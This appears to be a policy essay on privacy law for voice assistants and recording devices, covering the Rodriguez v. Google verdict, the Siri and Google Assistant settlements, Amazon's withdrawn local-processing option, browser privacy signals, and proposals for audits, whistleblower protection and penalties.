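### Rodriguez v. Google

Google offered a setting called Web & App Activity, with an additional switch for activity in apps and on sites that use Google's services. People who turned it off sued because Google still collected data on their activity in other companies' apps, although it removed their identities. In September 2025, a jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and the related wrong of intrusion upon seclusion, but not for violating California's computer data law. It awarded $425,651,947, or about $4 per class member, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in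 Privacy Trial*. Google responded that the decision was based on a misunderstanding of how its products work.

The users then asked Judge Richard Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California to stop Google from collecting this data, make it delete what it had and destroy any models built with the data, and appoint an outside monitor. He refused all of these requests in his *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026), writing that collecting the data was "not problematic in isolation". Google had broken the law by misdescribing what it did, and it had since changed the description.

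Google now tells users on its account page that, regardless of these settings, it can collect and use data that isn't associated with their account. People who turn the setting off today get a more honest explanation, but the setting doesn't stop any more collection than it did before. Google can also keep making money from the data it took unlawfully. Seeborg reasoned that the jury's award had already compensated the users for that.

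His reasoning is sensible if the wrong was a false statement. But it does little for someone who turned the setting off because they didn't want the data to exist. The maker of a smart speaker could respond to a similar verdict by adding a line to its privacy page explaining that it may keep anonymous transcripts after a user says "stop listening".

Seeborg turned down further requests from both sides in August 2026. MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026) quotes what he wrote about Google's attempt to undo the verdict: "Google took a shot at trial, and it lost." Google filed a notice of appeal in September.

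### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

Two other class actions were about assistants that activated by mistake. In *Lopez v. Apple*, users claimed that Siri recorded private conversations without being activated intentionally, and that Apple shared the recordings with outside contractors. *Kumandan v. Google* made similar claims about Google Assistant. Thubron reports in *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit* that both companies denied wrongdoing and settled. As a result, no jury decided whether accidental recording broke the law.

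Apple paid $95 million to settle claims that Siri secretly recorded users. The users' lawyers thought Apple might have owed roughly $1.5 billion after a trial, and Apple had made $705 billion in profit since September 2014 (Fortune, 2025). At that rate, Apple earned the amount of the settlement in about half a day. Apple also agreed to delete Siri recordings from before October 2019, according to OpenClassActions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*.

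The settlement that the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025) covered only people who had owned or bought a device with Siri. If a friend's HomePod recorded a visitor's conversation by mistake, the visitor got nothing unless they had owned or bought one too.

Google's settlement included other members of a user's household, but paid them little. The National Law Review's *Hey Google, That'll Be 68 Million!* gives the expected payments as $18 to $56 for people who had bought a Google device, and $2 to $10 for people whom Google had recorded by mistake or whose recordings it had passed to outside reviewers. The court had earlier refused to let the second group sue as a class, which weakened their bargaining position. The plaintiffs' lawyers received about $22.7 million, a third of the fund.

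| Case | Sum | Liability | State of any appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa (2023) | $25 million | Neither admitted nor denied | None, since both sides agreed to the order |
| Rodriguez v. Google | $425.7 million | Found by a jury on two of three claims; Google disputes it | Google began an appeal in September 2026 |
| Siri | $95 million | Denied | An objector appealed and withdrew in November 2025; payments began in January 2026 |
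| Google Assistant | $68 million | Denied | The court gave final approval on 13 October 2026; no appeal appears to be public |

### An option that Amazon withdrew

A company can also withdraw a privacy choice without breaking any promise. In March 2025, Amazon withdrew "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", an option to process voice commands on the speaker itself. In an email to the people who had turned it on, Amazon explained that new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud. Boing Boing's *No more opting out of Alexa getting your voice recordings for AI* (2025) reproduces the email.

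UNB's *Amazon to end little-used echo privacy feature that prevented voice recording transfers* reports that, according to Amazon, less than 0.03% of its customers used the option. This figure is a weak measure of demand because the option worked on only three Echo models, in the United States and in English. If the figure counts every Alexa customer, it includes many who could not have turned the option on.

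Customers could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, according to a statement in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. But they could no longer keep the recordings from leaving the house, and had to rely on Amazon's promise about what it would do with them. Someone who had bought an Echo because it could keep recordings at home could accept the change or stop using the speaker.

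Amazon gave notice and described the change accurately, so a law against deception offers little help. A regulator could require makers to keep any privacy control they advertise for as long as they support the device, or to refund owners who return the device if the control is removed. Makers would object that keeping the control ties them to old technology, and the requirement might discourage them from offering such controls at all, so a refund seems the better remedy. A physical microphone switch avoids the problem because the maker can't remove it remotely.

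### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Web browsers have already been used to test whether people can state a privacy preference once and have every company respect it. *Do Not Track*, which browsers began to adopt in 2011, added the line "DNT: 1" to each request for a web page. *Global Privacy Control*, introduced in 2020, adds "Sec-GPC: 1". The two signals are technically almost the same.

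Most websites ignored Do Not Track. A group of companies, researchers and privacy advocates spent years trying to write a standard for it but couldn't agree on what counted as tracking, and the group closed in 2019. In 2012, Microsoft announced that its browser would send the signal by default, and advertisers argued that it no longer expressed anyone's choice. California passed a law in 2013 that required websites to explain how they responded to the signal, but they could comply by saying they ignored it. But in 2023, a Berlin court ruled against LinkedIn for telling users that it didn't respond to Do Not Track, on the grounds that the signal could be a valid objection under the GDPR.

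Global Privacy Control succeeded where Do Not Track failed mainly because California's rules require businesses to treat it as a request not to sell or share the user's data. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring the signal. Tractor Supply, a chain of farm shops, paid $1.35 million in 2025 over several violations, including one involving such signals. From January 2027, browsers will have to offer Californians a setting that sends such a signal.

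Investigators can also test compliance easily, without the company's permission or a complaint from a customer. They visit a website with the signal switched on and check whether their browser still sends data to advertisers.

Global Privacy Control doesn't stop a website from collecting data for its own use. A similar signal for sound would let a watch summarise a stranger's conversation, as long as nobody sold the summary.

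### A signal for "do not record"

A phone could signal to nearby devices that its owner doesn't want to be recorded. The history of Do Not Track, a similar signal for web browsers, suggests that lawmakers should first define what the signal means. For instance, they could let a device keep a few seconds of sound in a buffer but forbid it to turn that sound into a transcript, summary or memory entry, or to use it for training. They could still allow live captions that nobody saves.

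The law would then have to say who must obey. If the duty fell only on device owners, a bystander would have to identify a stranger in a café and sue them. Manufacturers should therefore have to sell devices that respond to the signal from the start. An owner who tampered with a device to make it ignore the signal would be responsible for doing so.

Lawmakers would also need to decide whether phones may send the signal by default. If every phone sent it, ambient notetakers would hardly work in public, which some people would welcome and others would consider a serious loss. If people had to switch it on, those who had never heard of it would remain unprotected. Starting with a signal that users switch on themselves seems more practical, because notetaker makers couldn't then dismiss it as a company's preference rather than the user's, as happened when Microsoft turned on Do Not Track by default.

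The signal should not contain a fixed identifier, because shops could use it to track the people who care most about privacy. A device that receives the signal should reply, so that the person's phone can show whether nearby devices have accepted the request. A maker could program its devices to reply falsely, but the reply would be a statement by the maker, and a regulator could test it and punish the maker if it was false.

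The test could work much like the one for websites. An inspector would buy a watch in an ordinary shop, switch on the signal, read out some invented facts, and look for them in the watch's summaries. This would miss a copy that the maker keeps on a server, because finding that copy requires access to the company.

### Who inspects, and what they can see

A 2011 FTC order requires Google to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The users in *Rodriguez* complained about what Google had told people since 2016, so several assessments took place while Google was giving the explanation that a jury later found inadequate. Facebook was under a similar order. Its assessor, PwC, judged its privacy controls effective in a report covering early 2015 to early 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained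 data about millions of its users.

Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, found in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that privacy assessments under FTC orders often relied on the company's own claims about its controls. An assessor can confirm that a company has a deletion policy, trains its staff and holds meetings without checking whether a deleted sentence is gone.

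A useful audit would test whether the company actually obeys "don't record" or "forget that". The auditor would create ordinary accounts and speak invented facts, some with the device muted and others to be deleted afterward, as a customer would, then search the company's systems for them. The auditor would need a list of every place where the company sends speech or anything made from it, including transcripts, backups, contractors and training data, and permission to search each one. In the Alexa case, an auditor who searched only the main database of recordings might have missed the transcripts.

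An annual inspection isn't frequent enough by itself. The company should also have to repeat the test before releasing any update that changes how the product captures, stores or deletes speech, and the auditor should run some tests unannounced. Remote attestation could then show whether a server is still running the version that passed.

Another weakness of certification is that the company being certified usually pays for it. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, settled with the FTC in 2014 over claims that it had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual checks. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it, probably because dubious websites had more to gain from a seal. Certificates under the GDPR expire after at most three years, and the bodies that issue them need official accreditation,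 which should help. It would help more if a regulator chose the auditor and paid it from a fee charged to all makers.

Companies reasonably object that an auditor with this much access would see trade secrets and might see customers' conversations. Planting invented sentences reduces the risk to customers, because the auditor only has to search for those sentences. A confidentiality agreement can cover the code, as long as the company can't stop the auditor from publishing whether the product passed.

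The other objection is cost. Google's review of its private AI servers took 100 working days, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed $2,000 a day. Google could easily afford that, but a start-up selling its first wearable might not. Regulators could require less inspection for simpler designs. If a device stores nothing and its microphone has a physical switch, an engineer could check most of what matters in a few days. Makers would then have a financial reason to choose the simpler design.

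### Whistleblowers

Both lawsuits about accidental recordings followed disclosures by people who had listened to the recordings. In July 2019, a contractor for Google gave more than 1,000 Assistant recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, which found that 153 came from accidental activations. Later that month, a contractor told the Guardian that people reviewing Siri recordings regularly heard medical appointments, drug deals and couples having sex. The lawsuits against Google and Apple began within weeks.

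Users had no practical way to find this out. Only an insider can report who listened to a recording, even when outsiders can show that the speaker activated by mistake. Protecting insiders who report may therefore reveal more than further certification would, and it costs far less.

Whistleblower protection has to cover contractors, because companies often hire them to review recordings. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers them, and it applies to reports of breaches of data protection law. For people who go to the press, it applies mainly if they have already reported the problem and nobody acted, or if they have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. California's newer protections for employees of AI companies mostly cover catastrophic risks, so someone who found a hidden store of transcripts would have to rely on more general employment law. A whistleblower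 who leaks recordings also exposes the people in them, so a regulator should offer a secure way to report that a recording exists without copying it.

### Penalties

A penalty deters a company only if breaking the rule would cost more than it earns. Let G be the company's gain, p the chance that it gets caught and has to pay, and F the penalty. The penalty is large enough when

p × F > G, or F > G ÷ p

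If regulators catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain.

The *Rodriguez* verdict may have been too small to deter Google even if it had been certain of being caught. The users estimated Google's profit from their data at $2.36 billion, and the jury awarded 18% of that. Seeborg found the estimate insufficiently supported, so the award may have been a larger share of the actual profit. VentureBeat put the $25 million penalty in the Alexa case at about two days of Amazon's income. It was less than one day of the $3.2 billion profit that Amazon reported for the first quarter of 2023.

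Laws that set a sum for each violation can produce far larger penalties. California's eavesdropping law lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss. In a case about the period-tracking app Flo, Meta faces a proposed judgment of more than $1.1 billion for unlawfully obtaining users' data. Meta argues that this would violate its right to due process (Varona, 2026, *Meta Fights 'Monster' Proposed $1.1B CIPA Judgment*). The objection has some merit, since a fixed sum multiplied by millions of users may bear little relation to the harm. But an award of $4 each gives a company little reason to be careful.

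California uses a more measured approach for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. A broker that ignores a deletion request owes $200 for each day it delays. If it ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days, it would owe

1,000 × 30 × $200 = $6,000,000

The penalty starts small and grows until the broker complies, so a broker that quickly fixes an honest mistake pays little. The same rule could apply to an AI company that fails to carry out a forget request. Users may not notice the failure for years, so the daily charge would have to start when the company should have discovered it.

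Regulators can also make a company delete what it built with people's data. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company that had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with its users' photos. A company facing that remedy has much less reason to keep data it should have deleted, because it could lose the model as well as the data. But a court would be reluctant to order the destruction of a large language model that cost billions to train over a few thousand unlawfully kept transcripts, and a company that knew this would be less deterred.
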